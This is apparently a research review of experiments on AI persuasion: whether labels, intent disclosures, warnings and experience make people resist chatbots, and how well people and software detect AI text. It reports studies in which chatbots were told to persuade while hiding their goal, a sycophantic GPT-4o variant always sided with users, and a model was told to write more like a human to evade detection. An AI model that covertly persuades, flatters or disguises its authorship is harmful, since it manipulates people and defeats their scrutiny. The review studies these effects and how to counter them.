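Some sales tactics become more reassuring the more a buyer thinks about the seller's motives. Suppose a car dealer invites a buyer to have an independent mechanic inspect the car. The offer is a tactic to win the buyer's confidence, but it is also evidence about the car, because a dealer with a sound car risks little by making it, while a dealer hiding a fault could lose the sale.

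A more knowledgeable public could become harder to persuade with tricks but easier to persuade with evidence it can check. A model's benchmark score would then rise or fall depending on whether the model relied on tricks or evidence. This is a serious problem for the self-limiting hypothesis, because the instruction that made models most persuasive in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments was to use facts and evidence.

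*Lay Theories of Manipulation* (Khon, Johnson and Hang, 2020) found that people with a strong need to make sense of their surroundings detect persuasion both where it exists and where it doesn't. A public that became suspicious of AI might discount honest, balanced answers along with manipulative ones.

### What resistance to an AI would take

The model implies that to resist a chatbot, people need to notice the persuasion attempt, attribute a motive to it, and have some way to cope with it. Recognising that a machine wrote the text isn't enough. At least 98% of participants in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment knew they were talking to an AI, but it still moved them by about 13 points when they weren't told its intent.

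The earlier formula for a benchmark score, $S = E(1 - rd)$, treated the discount $d$ as a single number. The model suggests splitting it into parts:

$$d = m \times c \times k$$

Here $m$ is the share of people recognising the AI who also suspect a persuasive motive, $c$ is the share of those who act on that suspicion, and $k$ is the proportion of the effect that their response removes. Suppose the undiscounted effect is 10 points and everyone recognises the AI. If 40% suspect a motive, half of those respond, and responding halves the effect, then $d$ is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1 and the score is 9. Doubling the share who suspect a motive lowers the score only to 8. If few people suspect a motive and act on it, the public could become expert at spotting AI text without the score changing much.

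A chatbot's motive is harder to identify than a car dealer's. It could be the motive of the company that trained the model or the campaign that wrote its instructions, or there may be no motive at all. The same model may argue for a tax policy in one window and suggest a recipe in another, with no visible sign of whether it has been told to persuade. People therefore rely on their own theories about the chatbot. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) argue in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* that someone who imagines a chatbot drawing on all available knowledge may defer to it, while someone who thinks it is politically biased may resist before it has made an argument.

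Wardle and colleagues also describe resistance that doesn't require suspecting a motive. They studied transcripts from an experiment in which a chatbot tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Some participants dismissed it as well-meaning but naive. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." In Friestad and Wright's terms, these people were using agent knowledge, because they had judged the chatbot's character and found it too gullible to be believed. More capable models might make that dismissal harder to sustain.

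People may be worst equipped for the coping step. They can argue back, look for another source, or change their minds less than the argument seems to warrant. Arguing back requires knowledge of the topic, and in a conversation about policy the AI will usually have far more of it. Discounting the argument requires no such knowledge, so it is the easiest response for a wary public to adopt, but it makes people resist good arguments as much as bad ones.

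### One chatbot or all of them

The lesson people take from a bad experience may apply only to the persuader involved. A buyer who concludes that one dealer lies has gained knowledge about that dealer (agent knowledge) and will be just as unprepared at the next dealership. Concluding that dealers in general invent rival customers would help the buyer more, because knowledge of a tactic (persuasion knowledge) can be used with any dealer.

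Only lessons that people apply to chatbots in general would change a benchmark score, because each round recruits new participants and usually tests a new model. Suppose a tenth of the public catches one company's chatbot slanting its answers and responds half as much to it from then on. The next year, researchers test a different company's model, which would score 10 points if nobody resisted it. If people learned only about the first chatbot, the new model still scores 10. If that tenth concluded that chatbots in general may be trying to persuade them, and so halve their response to the new model too, it scores 10 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.5), or 9.5.

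Even then the drop is small, because nine-tenths of the public never had the experience. It would be large only if many people learned the lesson second-hand, from news reports, friends or school. If the lesson reached half the public with the same force, the score would be 7.5. Orchinik and Rand's results suggest that a general lesson can be very short. Their warning described what language models as a class can do, and also telling people which way their own chatbot would argue had no detectable additional effect. But participants read the warning just before the conversation, when the chatbot's motive was easiest to bring to mind. Someone who read the same paragraph in a newspaper last year might not think of it in time.

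The distinction between a single persuader and a class is also less clear for AI than for car dealers. Many people know only one AI brand, such as ChatGPT, and may treat every model released under that name as the same agent. They would then apply what they learned about an old version to the new one, but only in tests that reveal the brand. Other people may define the class more broadly and distrust any long, well-organised message from a stranger. That would lower human debaters' scores too, and leave the AI's lead over them roughly unchanged.

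Eisend and Tarrahi (2022), in *How Marketer Actions Influence Persuasion Knowledge*, report a nonlinear relationship between marketers' actions and people's persuasion knowledge. Twice as many AI messages may therefore not make people twice as wary.

### Is a list of facts a tactic?

A change of meaning can happen only if there is a tactic for people to reinterpret. Flattery and false deadlines are easy to identify once someone has pointed them out. The AI in the contest with debaters mostly made factual claims, which are harder to see as a tactic because honest advisers also give reasons.

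The length of the list is the easiest part to reinterpret. Once people realise that a chatbot can produce dozens of facts for almost any position, they learn as little about the strength of the case from the number of facts as they do about the rival customer from the dealer's remark.

But if people change their minds because of the content of individual claims, that insight protects them much less. A true and relevant fact is still a reason to change one's mind, whoever supplies it and however easily. The AI can persuade unfairly by inventing facts, which people are bad at spotting, or by omitting them, which leaves no trace in the conversation. To notice an omission, a reader has to know the topic already or look it up.

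Readers can still suspect that something is missing without knowing what it is. Orchinik and Rand warned people that a language model may emphasise one side of an issue, and that seems to have been enough to make them more cautious. It is less clear whether many people would become suspicious without a warning, but chatbots make this suspicion unusually easy to learn. Anyone who asks a chatbot for the opposite case will get another long list of facts within seconds, which few car buyers could get from a dealer.

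## Can readers recognise machine-written text?

Most readers can't reliably tell machine-written text from human writing, but some people who use chatbots for their own writing can, and so can the best software. When nobody tells readers what they are reading, this ability determines $r$, the share who recognise the AI, in the formula $S = E(1 - rd)$. People who open ChatGPT know that an AI wrote the text, but people reading a post, an article or a campaign text often have only the words to judge by.

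### Shared mistakes

Shortly before ChatGPT came out, people did little better than guess when asked to recognise AI-written text. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022), 4,600 people judged whether a human or an AI had written job, dating and home-rental profiles. In the three main experiments, they were right 50–52% of the time. Paying them for correct answers didn't help, and neither did telling them after each answer whether they were right.

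People agreed with one another more often than they would have by guessing, so they seem to have shared wrong ideas. They took grammatical mistakes and long words as signs of AI, although both were more common in the human profiles. They also read first-person writing and mentions of family as signs of a human, although these were no more common in human profiles than in AI ones.

The profiles did contain some usable clues to who wrote them. A separate group marked which ones were repetitive or made no sense, without guessing the author. Those marks alone were enough to tell whether the author was a human or an AI 58.8% of the time. When the researchers selected AI profiles with features that people associate with humans, readers judged 65.7% of them to be human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that humans had written.

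### People who write with chatbots

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found readers who were much better at recognising AI text. They paid freelancers to judge non-fiction articles of up to 1,000 words, half from American publications and half written by an AI given the same headlines. In the first batch of 60, which used GPT-4o, four people who never used language models, or never used them for writing, caught 57% of the AI articles but also flagged 52% of the human ones. Five people who often used the models for writing caught 93% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 3% of the human ones. The majority vote of those five was wrong on one of the 300 articles across five batches. None of them had training or feedback.

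Five people are too few to show how common this skill is, and these five weren't chosen at random. One stood out in an early trial, and the researchers then looked for four more with similar backgrounds. Several worked as editors or copywriters, so part of the skill may come from years of attention to prose. They also read closely, because they had to write a paragraph explaining each verdict.

*Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2026) offers some support from a wider range of material. It reports that 19 annotators told machine-written text from human text with an average accuracy of 87.6% across nine languages. But the preprint describes them as researchers who work on language models, chosen to find the upper limit of human ability.

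Using AI often may not be enough to learn to recognise its writing. *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) tested 254 Czech speakers and found that how often they used AI in daily life made a negligible difference to how well they spotted AI text. This finding and the earlier one could both be right. Asking a chatbot for recipes or travel advice probably teaches people less about its style than editing its drafts does. The groups also read very different amounts of text, and the Czech passages were only about 100 words long. If the type of use does matter, a large rise in chatbot use could leave most of the public no better at spotting AI text.

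### Ordinary readers now

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 covering text, images and voices. Detection accuracy varied widely but was generally close to chance.

Readers whose accuracy is near 50% can still have a slight ability to recognise AI text. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), readers were right in 49.1% of 856 judgments, but they could also answer "don't know", and about three-quarters of the posts were AI-altered. They labelled 43% of the AI-altered posts and 22% of the human ones as AI, so they were about twice as likely to suspect an AI-altered post, even though they missed most of them.

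The strongest claim that people can't tell AI text from human text rests on weaker data. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) found no reliable difference in how 1,054 people rated human and AI news. But about 98% of the items came from AI, so there were very few human articles for comparison, and the newest model was GPT-4o.

Newer models aren't necessarily harder to spot. *Represented but misread* (2026) mentions an unpublished experiment in which readers judged German messages from students, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. For a random pair of one AI message and one human message, the readers' judgments would correctly identify which was which about 82% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The experiment used only one set of short messages, so readers may do better or worse on other text.

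### Does practice help?

In the preprint *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička et al., 2025), participants each saw 17 pairs of passages and picked the human-written one in each pair. One passage came from a Czech text collection, and GPT-4o had written the other as a continuation of the same source. Half the participants learned after each pair whether they were right. They scored 65.1%, compared with 55.4% for those without feedback. Feedback also made their confidence more accurate, whereas people without it made the most mistakes when they felt most certain.

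A gain of ten percentage points from a single session is substantial, but the experiment used text from only one model and didn't test whether the skill carried over to others. *TURING* (2026), by contrast, reports a practice effect of only 0.1–0.2%, and *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites earlier training that raised accuracy to only about 55%.

Loth and colleagues report that accuracy rose over the first 15–20 articles and fell after about 30, which they attribute to fatigue. But their figures are inconsistent. They say everyone judged at least five articles, which would make more than 5,000 judgments, yet they count only 2,318. The pattern is plausible but needs a better test.

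Russell and colleagues provide the closest evidence on newer models, because OpenAI released o1-pro during their study. Experience carried over for four of the five frequent users, who each still caught at least 90% of o1-pro's articles. The fifth fell from 93% in the previous batch to 17%, and then to zero in the last batch, where the researchers had told o1-pro to write more like a human.

### What software can detect

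Software now recognises AI-written text much better than most readers do. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked general-purpose AI models to judge who had written a document. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of the fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts. That matched Pangram, a commercial detector whose maker employs one of the researchers. Mixed authorship was harder to judge, and when a person had supplied the ideas and an AI had written or edited the prose, the best model classified the prose correctly 81% of the time.

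If phones and websites showed such verdicts beside a text, $r$ could rise quickly without readers learning anything. But experiments with AI labels give reason to doubt that the verdicts would make the text less persuasive.

Software that spots persuasion might also help readers, whoever wrote the text. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues, 2026) introduces Persuaficial, a collection of about 65,000 AI-written texts for testing this kind of detection. The researchers took human texts from news articles, diplomats' posts and ChangeMyView, and had four language models paraphrase them, make their persuasion stronger or subtler, or write a new persuasive text from a summary. Four models then judged whether each text was persuasive. No human readers took part in the detection test, and the models did not have to say whether an AI had written the text.

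The researchers scored detection with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises as a detector catches more persuasive texts and wrongly flags fewer others. For English texts, the score was 9.75% higher on texts that AI wrote from a summary than on the human originals, and 5.33% higher when the AI had strengthened the persuasion. It was 20.42% lower when the AI had made the persuasion subtle. The score of one detector, GPT-4.1 Mini, fell from 0.74 to 0.40 on the news texts.

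The subtle versions may have been harder to detect partly because they contained less persuasion. Trained annotators agreed that nearly all of a 400-text sample was still persuasive, but nobody measured how much any of it would change a reader's mind. The result is still relevant to $m$, the share of people who suspect a persuasive motive. If readers detect persuasion as the software does, they will notice a chatbot's obvious appeals but miss its subtle ones. Long lists of facts, which worked best in the conversation experiments, could be among the subtle ones, although Persuaficial did not test them.

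### Why cues expire

A stylistic cue is useful only while it is more common in AI text than in human text. Suppose a phrase appears in 20% of AI texts and 2% of human ones, and a reader sees equal numbers of each. A text containing the phrase then has a 20 / (20 + 2), or 91%, chance of being AI-written. A few years later, new models use the phrase in 8% of their texts, and people have picked it up and use it just as often. The chance is now 50%, so the phrase no longer helps the reader identify AI text. A reader who still relies on it will catch fewer than half as many AI texts as before and wrongly accuse four times as many human writers.

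The first half of that change comes from the models. The reader whom o1-pro fooled had treated informal language as a sign of a human writer, and o1-pro wrote more informally than earlier models. The other four relied on other cues, such as an article's flow or how natural its quotations sounded, and those still worked. Jakesch and colleagues warned in 2022 that later models might make learned cues useless.

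Simple software has the same weakness. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) found that detectors that were close to the best on familiar material did much worse when the subject or the model changed. The strongest systems seem to rely on more general patterns. Desai and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 which model had written each text. It named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026, yet it almost always identified the company when that was Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Evidently, a new model can share a recognisable style with others from the same company even when the model itself is unfamiliar.

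The change also comes from how people write. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared 135,389 academic documents before and after professional editing. Editing has altered detectors' scores less since ChatGPT appeared, and the study interprets this as a sign that current writing already resembles what detectors look for. Some writers may have run their drafts through a chatbot before sending them to the editor. Either way, the differences readers rely on to recognise machine-written text are shrinking.

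Recognition could therefore rise for a while and then fall, depending on whether people learn new cues faster than old ones stop working. People who edit AI drafts every week will probably keep up. Someone who learned a list of telltale words from a newspaper in 2024 may now be worse at recognising AI text than someone who never read it, because the list makes them confident in outdated cues.

### False alarms

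Readers who look for AI text will also suspect people. How often they do so depends on their error rates and on how much of what they read comes from AI. Let $b$ be the share of texts that are AI-written, $h$ the share of those that a reader catches, and $f$ the share of human texts that the reader wrongly flags. Then

$$\text{share of flagged texts that are human} = \frac{(1-b)f}{(1-b)f + bh}$$

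If 100 of 1,000 posts are AI-written, a reader with the error rates from the LinkedIn study would correctly flag 43 of the AI posts. The reader would also wrongly flag 198 of the 900 posts written by people, or 22%. So 82% of the 241 flagged posts would be written by people.

| Who is judging | AI texts caught | Human texts flagged | Human share of flagged texts, if 10% are AI | Human share of flagged texts, if 50% are AI |
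|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers of LinkedIn posts | 43% | 22% | 82% | 34% |
| Frequent users in Russell and colleagues' first batch | 93% | 3% | 24% | 3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon in Desai and colleagues' main test | 97% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

The rows come from different kinds of text, so they are not directly comparable, but the differences are large enough to matter. Even the software's figure is a best case. On news articles published after its release, Gemini flagged 0.5% of those that Pangram considered human. At that rate, about 4% of its flags would be wrong if a tenth of texts were AI-written. Some of the articles it flagged, however, may have been written by newer models that Pangram failed to detect.

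False alarms make human writers less persuasive too. Suppose an AI post and a human post would each move readers by 10 points, and readers discount anything they flag by 40%. With the LinkedIn error rates, the AI post's effect falls to 10 × (1 − 0.43 × 0.4), or about 8.3, and the human post's to 10 × (1 − 0.22 × 0.4), or about 9.1. The human post loses about half as much as the AI post. With the error rates of Russell and colleagues' inexperienced readers, who flagged human and AI articles almost equally often, the two would lose nearly the same amount. Apparent resistance to AI would then be distrust of writing in general. Loth and colleagues found a group of readers, whom they call "Skeptics", who gave everything low ratings whoever had written it.

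Readers' suspicion of AI text will harm some human writers more than others. A participant in *LLM or Human?* (2026) suspected that an AI had written a human research abstract because it read like the work of a non-native English speaker. Russell and colleagues' experts sometimes misjudged human journalists who used words the experts associated with AI. An accusation is hard to disprove because a finished text carries no record of how its author wrote it. In May 2026, the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize faced accusations of using AI. Granta, which had published the story, was widely mocked for asking Claude whether a machine had written it. The writer was innocent of misconduct, according to Desai and colleagues, but the suspicion had already spread.

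## Does knowing about the AI weaken its persuasion?

A source label, which tells people that a message comes from an AI or that they are talking to one, usually doesn't make the AI less persuasive, but an intent disclosure, which tells them that someone has instructed the AI to persuade them, can halve its effect. Researchers can estimate $d$, the discount in the formula $S = E(1 - rd)$, by randomly varying what people are told.

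### Labels on written arguments

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. One group was told that an expert AI model had generated the argument, another was told that a human policy expert had written it, and the rest saw no author. The arguments raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 0–100 scale, and 92% of the people who saw a label believed it.

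The labels made no significant difference. Readers who saw the AI label moved 1.04 points less than those who saw the human label (95% confidence interval from 2.89 less to 0.80 more) and 0.11 points more than those who saw no label (from 1.73 less to 1.96 more).

The best estimate of the drop in persuasion is zero, but the second interval is also consistent with a modest one. A drop of 1.73 points would be 18% of the average effect. The label changed the beliefs of only about 64% of readers, because 31% of the unlabelled group already thought an AI had written the argument, compared with about 95% of those who saw the AI label. If the drop came entirely from that 64%, they would have moved 2.7 points less (1.73 / 0.64), a reduction of about 28%.

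Both labels contained the word "expert", which may have made the AI sound more credible than a plain label would. Older readers moved 3.13 points less with the AI label than with the human one. But people with more experience with AI tools reacted to the labels much like everyone else, so there was no sign that using the tools had led them to discount AI text.

Labels do reduce belief in AI-generated images. In two experiments, *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that a label lowered belief in a post's main claim by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. Labels probably affect images differently from written arguments because a photograph of an event is evidence only if a camera recorded it. Learning that an AI made the image removes most of the reason to believe it, while the facts in a written argument can still persuade readers who know an AI wrote it.

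### When everyone already knows

In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested whether an AI label makes a chatbot less persuasive in live conversation. They had 1,500 UK adults talk with GPT-5.6 Terra, using the fact-heavy prompt from Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments. In each chat, the model argued for one of 60 policies on which AI had been especially persuasive in those experiments. Support rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no label and by 13.1 among those who saw a prominent one before and during the chat. The researchers could rule out a difference of more than 3.7 points in either direction.

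The label added no information for people who already knew they were talking to an AI. Of those who saw no label, 29.5% remembered seeing one. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to make sure that users know when they are talking to an AI. That rule may be worthwhile for other reasons, but it is unlikely to make an obvious chatbot less persuasive.

Almost everybody knew they were talking to an AI, so this comparison can't show how they would have responded if they had thought the chatbot was human. To find that out, researchers have to deceive some participants.

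In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o talked with 955 people and argued against a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief that each person held. The researchers introduced it to some people as an AI and to others as an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for other beliefs, with no significant difference between the AI and "expert" groups. The deception only partly worked. In the "expert" group, 45% clearly described their partner as human and 21% suspected an AI, while the rest wrote too little to tell.

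A later experiment found a large difference. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, recruited people with negative views of the COVID-19 vaccine and kept 554 for the analysis. Claude Sonnet 4 argued against a COVID-19 conspiracy theory that each person believed. Some people thought they were talking to a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, and the researchers added delays and spelling mistakes to make this believable. Compared with a control conversation about the fire service, confidence in the theory fell by 7.9 points with the AI label and 13.8 with the human one. The discount for knowing the source was therefore

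$$d = 1 - \frac{7.9}{13.8} \approx 43\%$$

Participants also rated the AI as less neutral than the supposed human, even though the same model wrote the replies in both groups. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people may have become more cautious about language models since the earlier experiment, which would be a sign of audience drift.

There are other explanations. People may distrust AI more on health than on other subjects, and vaccine sceptics may differ from the people in the earlier study. Ballot and colleagues also excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. The people left in the human-label group may have been more trusting, which would make the human label look more persuasive than it was. Repeating one of the two experiments unchanged would test for drift much better than comparing them does.

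### Telling people about the intent

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's third group saw the same AI label plus a disclosure of the chatbot's intent. A card showed which position the chatbot would argue for, quoted its instructions and revealed that it was supposed to hide its goal. People had to keep the card open for at least ten seconds, and a banner repeated that the chatbot's job was to change their opinion. Their support rose by 6.3 points. After adjusting for starting opinions, the researchers estimated that the rise was 6.8 points smaller than in the group with no notice, a reduction of about 54%.

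The disclosure made people more aware of the persuasion attempt and more inclined to resist it. After the conversation, participants rated statements about their reactions, including whether they had been aware of an attempt to persuade them. Persuasion knowledge, which measures this awareness, was 0.71 points higher on a seven-point scale than in the group that saw only the AI label. Counterarguing (looking for flaws and silently disagreeing) was 0.49 points higher. Anger was only 0.13 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

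People answered those questions after giving their final opinion, so some may have reported more counterarguing because their opinions had changed less. The transcripts avoid that problem. Among people who saw the intent disclosure, 15.5% openly disagreed at least once, with phrases such as "not convinced", compared with 7.1% of those who saw no notice. This fits the older research on warnings, in which people resisted by thinking of arguments for their own side.

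Even without a notice, people scored about 4.6 out of 7 on persuasion knowledge, so many of them had noticed the persuasion attempt by the end. The disclosure may have worked partly because it came early, so people could question every claim from the start when they might otherwise have accepted several before working out the goal.

Campaigns have little reason to disclose their use of AI, because people who saw the disclosure found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for organisations that use them.

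If a developer began telling a benchmark's participants between two rounds of testing that the AI was meant to persuade them, the score could halve even if the audience had not changed. A benchmark that already discloses this intent, as Chen, Kalla and Le's appears to, may have a score that reflects much of this drop from the start, which would leave it less room to decay.

### Warnings about AI in general

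Orchinik and Rand tested their short general warning in two experiments with Americans. The warning said that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side. In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 argued about housing policy with 1,992 people. In the second, Grok 4.5 argued with 1,216 people about one of fifteen political questions.

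Across the two experiments combined, warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). Some people in the second experiment also learned which way the chatbot would argue. This more specific warning reduced the change by 3.50 points, about the same as the general warning's 3.23. Both results from the second experiment were close to the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the combined estimate is more reliable than either.

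The true discount may be larger than 48%. Neither experiment had a control group that talked about something neutral, and the AI usually argued against people's starting views. People who first give an extreme answer often give a milder one the second time, even if nobody argues with them. Suppose unwarned people move 8 points and warned people move 4, but 2 points of each change would have happened anyway. The warning would appear to reduce persuasion by 50% (4 of 8 points), but the actual reduction would be 67% (4 of 6).

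The warning did not significantly reduce trust in AI. Trust fell by 0.83 points on a 0–100 scale, with an interval from a fall of 2.35 to a rise of 0.69. The public could therefore become much harder to persuade without an obvious change in polls about trust in AI.

Other warnings have had smaller effects. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with GPT-4.1 about an economic misconception they held, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read that the model's training data leaned towards the political party they opposed. Others also read about donations and remarks by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that linked him to that party. Another group read an even-handed notice that AI can be biased despite its makers' efforts.

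| What people learned beforehand | Experiment | Reduction in opinion change |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot is an AI | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | None detected |
| The chatbot is an AI with instructions to win support for a stated policy | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | 54% |
| People can prompt language models to persuade, and they may be one-sided | Orchinik and Rand | 46% |
| AI can be biased despite its makers' efforts | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 2%, which could be chance |
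| ChatGPT's training data leans towards the other party | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 23% |
| The same, plus Altman's links to that party | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 28% |

The even-handed notice and Orchinik and Rand's general warning both mention bias, but only the general warning also mentions a motive, which may be why it worked so much better. If so, a public that learns only that "AI can be biased" will be almost as easy to persuade as before. But the topics also differed, since one study was about correcting economic misconceptions and the other was about changing political attitudes.

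Small changes in wording also mattered in a medical task. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found that people followed fewer of an AI's wrong suggestions when a notice emphasised how often the AI was wrong rather than how often it was right.

### A fifteen-minute lesson

A longer lesson might build resistance without a warning about the conversation ahead. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested LLMimic, a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which people play a language model in training. They predict words, imitate example answers and choose between replies, and they see how a model can learn to persuade.

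The researchers randomly assigned 274 Americans to the tutorial or a video about the history of AI. Each person then chatted with one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, another asked for money without a good reason (OpenAI's MakeMePay test, with a human as the target), and the third promoted a particular hotel.

The tutorial reduced the odds of giving in by 42% (odds ratio 0.58), which would lower a 50% chance of being persuaded to 37% (0.58 / 1.58). The result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045), and participants knew that any money they gave was imaginary.

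Scores on a questionnaire about AI knowledge rose from 51.4 to 55.2 out of 70, but people with higher scores were no harder to persuade. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups, so it doesn't explain the result either. The tutorial included examples of manipulation, and people may have learned more from those than from the lessons on how models work. General AI education might therefore do little to build resistance unless it also covers persuasion.

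The experiment also gives a rare check on whether AIs standing in for people are persuaded as often as real people. Without the tutorial, 32.4% of people in the MakeMePay scenario agreed to pay. Fan and colleagues note that OpenAI had reported success rates of up to 57% for the same model when another AI played the person being persuaded.

### When warnings lower trust but not influence

Orchinik and Rand's warning reduced persuasion without clearly reducing trust. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse. In the study, 2,610 people used a version of GPT-4o that always took their side to discuss a real personal conflict. Some saw a banner throughout the chat warning that the AI might agree with them even when they were wrong. For some of these people, the banner added that this could harm their relationships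 and well-being.

Both versions of the banner lowered trust in the chatbot, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations depending on the measure. But people who saw a banner were about as convinced that they had been right, and about as willing to repair the relationship, as people who saw none. The intervals don't rule out small benefits, such as a fall of up to 0.2 standard deviations in how right people felt.

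*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 people in which a writing assistant suggested sentence endings that favoured one side of an issue. Participants’ opinions moved towards that side, and here too, warning them about the bias before or after they wrote did not reduce the shift.

These cases may differ from political debate because they give people less to argue against. Someone who knows that a chatbot is promoting a policy can look for flaws in its argument. Flattery offers no argument to examine, and a biased autocomplete works partly by suggesting sentences that people adopt as their own. If this explanation is right, a wary public could lower scores on debate-style benchmarks while AI influenced people just as much in other ways.

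### From a warning to a wary public

These experiments show that researchers can make AI text much less persuasive within minutes, but not that the public is becoming more resistant by itself. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's groups all took part in the same week, so the gap between them measures the effect of a notice rather than a change in audiences over time. People who saw no notice still moved by 12.6 points, more than three years after ChatGPT's release. Whatever they had learned about chatbots by then, a short notice card could still halve the effect.

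It is also unclear how long a warning's effect lasts. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr kept their banner on the screen throughout, and neither they nor Orchinik and Rand tested people again in a later conversation without a reminder. Fan and colleagues didn't test whether their tutorial's effect lasted either. Repeating a warning might not solve the problem because, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out, users may stop paying attention to one they see every day.

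People may also discount accurate arguments from an AI. DiGiuseppe and Robison instructed their chatbot to tell the truth and argue for the view most academic economists hold. Among people who strongly believed a misconception, 34.4% of those who received no warning abandoned it, compared with 22.1% of those who received the stronger message about party bias. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, agreement fell for both the charity donation and the baseless request for money, but the groups were too small to compare the two reductions reliably.

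Finally, participants may infer from a warning what the researchers expect. Someone who reads that a chatbot is meant to change their opinion, and then sees the same opinion question again, may report less change to avoid looking gullible, even if their private view moved as far as anyone else's.

This probably isn't the whole explanation. DiGiuseppe and Robison's even-handed notice also encouraged caution but had almost no effect, and Ibrahim and colleagues' warnings did not clearly change people's ratings of how right they had been. The extra disagreement in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's transcripts came before the final question, although someone trying to act like a sceptical participant might also disagree more. A better check would be to ask people's opinions weeks later in a seemingly unrelated survey, when they would have less reason to give the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

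## Does resistance grow with experience?

People can become harder for an AI to persuade as they gain experience with it, but researchers have shown this clearly only in a quiz where people could catch the AI's wrong answers. In studies that lasted weeks, people's reactions changed little, and their trust in the AI sometimes rose. Both findings matter for benchmarks because most people learn about chatbots by using them and never see a researcher's warning.

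### Ten questions with an adviser

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, recruited 1,242 people on Prolific, 354 as persuaders and 888 to take a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Software randomly assigned each quiz taker a human persuader, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or no persuader. For each question, it also randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer.

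Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when a quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for. The quiz takers knew that their partner could be a human or an AI and that the advice might not help.

Compliance, the share of questions on which people chose the answer their persuader argued for, averaged 67.5% with Claude and 59.9% with human persuaders. Someone who ignored the persuader would score about 50%, because the persuader was equally likely to argue for either answer.

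Claude's lead shrank as the quiz went on. It started about 13 points above the human level and lost about 1.0 point with each further question, while compliance with human persuaders stayed flat. There are nine steps from the first question to the tenth, so the lead at the end was

$$13 - 9 \times 1.0 = 4 \text{ points}$$

If the human level was about 60%, compliance with Claude would have fallen from 73% to 64% in one sitting. People who ignored Claude would comply 50% of the time, so its effect would have fallen by about two-fifths, from 23 points to 14.

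A follow-up study with DeepSeek v3 found a similar decline. DeepSeek started about 7 points above the human level and lost 0.8 points per question, which would bring it level with humans by the tenth question (7 − 9 × 0.8 = −0.2). The follow-up had no human persuaders, so the human level comes from the first study, but the decline doesn't depend on that comparison.

### Catching the adviser out

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek v3 | Paid humans |
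|---|---|---|---|
| Change in compliance per question, wrong advice (points) | −1.58 | −1.29 | −0.03 |
| Change in compliance per question, right advice (points) | −0.45 | −0.43 | +0.24 |
| Compliance before a confident rejection | 72.6% | 67.0% | 60.0% |
| Compliance after a confident rejection | 60.5% | 57.4% | 59.1% |

Compliance fell mostly when Claude's advice was wrong. Over the whole quiz, it fell by about 14 points for wrong answers and about 4 points for right ones, and the smaller drop could be due to chance. People seem to have become more careful about which answers to accept. If they had simply started to ignore Claude, they would have followed its right answers less often too.

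The last two rows of the table concern quiz takers who caught their persuader arguing for the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues counted a confident rejection whenever the quiz taker stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer despite the persuader's argument. After a confident rejection, quiz takers followed both AI models much less often but followed human persuaders about as often as before.

Claude's confident style may explain why its mistakes hurt it more. It used more words like "absolutely" and "completely" than the human persuaders did, and persuaders who used more of these words got higher compliance. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which confidence made an adviser more credible at first, but could make the adviser less credible once a claim turned out to be false. Claude's style could therefore have helped it at the start of the quiz and hurt it later.

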